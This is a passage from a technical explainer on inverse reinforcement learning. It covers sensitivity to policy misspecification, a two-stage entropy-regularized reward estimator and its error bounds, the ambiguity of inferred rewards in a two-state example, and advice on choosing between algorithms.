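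*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether small misspecifications, including slight errors in the observed policy, cause only small errors in the reward. In the two-state example, the size of the reward error depends strongly on the expert's policy. An error of 0.01 in the probability that the expert chooses "go" changes the fitted $\theta$ by about 0.07 when that probability is 0.547, but by 0.4 to 0.5 when it is 0.95. Rewards inferred from nearly deterministic experts therefore deserve extra caution.

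### Estimating the reward without alternation

The formula of Cao and colleagues suggests a method that avoids lag altogether: estimate the expert's policy first, and then solve for the reward. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such a two-stage estimator. At temperature $\lambda$, it works as follows:

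1. Fit a policy $\hat\pi$ to the expert's choices by penalized maximum likelihood.
2. Set $\hat r(s,a)=\lambda\log\hat\pi(a|s)$, which is one reward compatible with $\hat\pi$.
3. Find the function $f$ that minimizes the mean square of $\hat r(s,a)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]$ over the states and actions in the expert's long-run distribution.
4. Return that expression as the reward.

The reward never changes while a policy is training, so there is no tracking error. The estimator also needs no reinforcement learning, because step 3 is a linear least-squares problem.

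The guarantee compares the result $\hat R$ with the least-squares reward $R_{LS}$ that the true expert policy would give. With high probability, up to a constant factor,

$$\|\hat R-R_{LS}\|^2\;\lesssim\;\lambda^2\Big(\log\frac1{p_{\min}}+2\Big)\Big[\Delta+\frac{\mathfrak{C}_N\,\tau_{\text{mix}}}{N}\Big].$$

The left side is a mean square over the expert's long-run distribution. $N$ is the number of observed state–action pairs, and $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ measures how long the chain takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. $\Delta$ is the error of the best policy in the fitted class, including its penalty. $\mathfrak{C}_N$ depends on the size of the class and grows only logarithmically with $N$. The constant $p_{\min}$ is the smallest action probability the class allows. Without this limit, an action that never appears in the data could get a reward of minus infinity.

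When states have $d$ dimensions and the soft Q-function has smoothness $\beta$, the squared error falls as $N^{-2\beta/(d+2\beta)}$, up to logarithmic factors. At $\beta=2$, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 11 times as much in ten. A lower bound for a closely related problem has the same exponent, so no method could avoid this growth in that problem.

This guarantee assumes an exact solution to step 3, which requires the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run distribution. Belomestny and colleagues also give a version that works from samples, which represents functions with a finite basis and solves the linear equations by two-timescale stochastic approximation on a second, independent expert trajectory. Its error bound adds an error from the finite basis, an error from using $\hat\pi$ in place of the expert's policy, and a stochastic-approximation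 error of order $1/\sqrt N$. The error from using $\hat\pi$ contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.9$, and its other constants may grow quickly with the basis.

The target $R_{LS}$ is a convention for choosing one compatible reward, and Belomestny and colleagues say it doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the two-state example it gives $-0.33$ for "stay", $0.15$ for "go" and $0.13$ in state 1, instead of the true values 0, 0 and 1. If "go" starts to fail half the time, the predicted probability that the expert chooses it rises from 0.547 to 0.576 under this reward, but the true probability falls to 0.528.

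An analyst who knows from another source that state 0 gives no reward can fix this by replacing step 3 with solving for the $f$ that makes both rewards in that state zero. With the expert's exact policy, this gives $f(0)=7.914$ and $f(1)=8.123$, so $\theta=f(1)-0.9f(0)=1$. This recovers the true reward by solving three linear equations, with no policy updates.

### Choosing an algorithm

If the problem has a few thousand states and known transitions, solving the inner problem fully at each reward step is usually the best choice. It takes little time at that size, removes lag, and leaves fewer settings to tune. It also provides the reference solution for testing a faster algorithm.

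One warm-started policy update per reward step makes sense when policy evaluation is accurate and simulated trajectories take little time to generate. Small reward steps then control the lag and average out the noise. This is also the setting that the single-loop theorems describe best.

With neural networks, several policy updates per reward step are safer than one. The frozen-reward test can help choose the number, which is high enough when further policy training changes the feature gap by no more than the gap's noise. It helps to repeat the test late in the run, when the bias matters most. If the gap still depends on which critic the learner uses, it is better to improve the critic before adding more updates.

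The two-stage estimator suits large datasets of discrete choices where simulation is impossible or slow, provided the data cover the states that matter. Like Hotz and Miller's method, it works poorly when data are scarce, as when a robot learns from one demonstration, because errors in the estimated policy directly cause errors in the estimated reward.

When both approaches are feasible, it helps to run them on the same data and compare the advantages they imply. If the advantages differ, the estimated policy and the single-loop learner's lag are worth checking before changing the reward class. If the advantages match but the learned rewards predict badly in a new environment, the likely causes are errors in the model of the expert and the part of the reward that the data don't determine. Observing the expert in another environment will then help more than further optimization.
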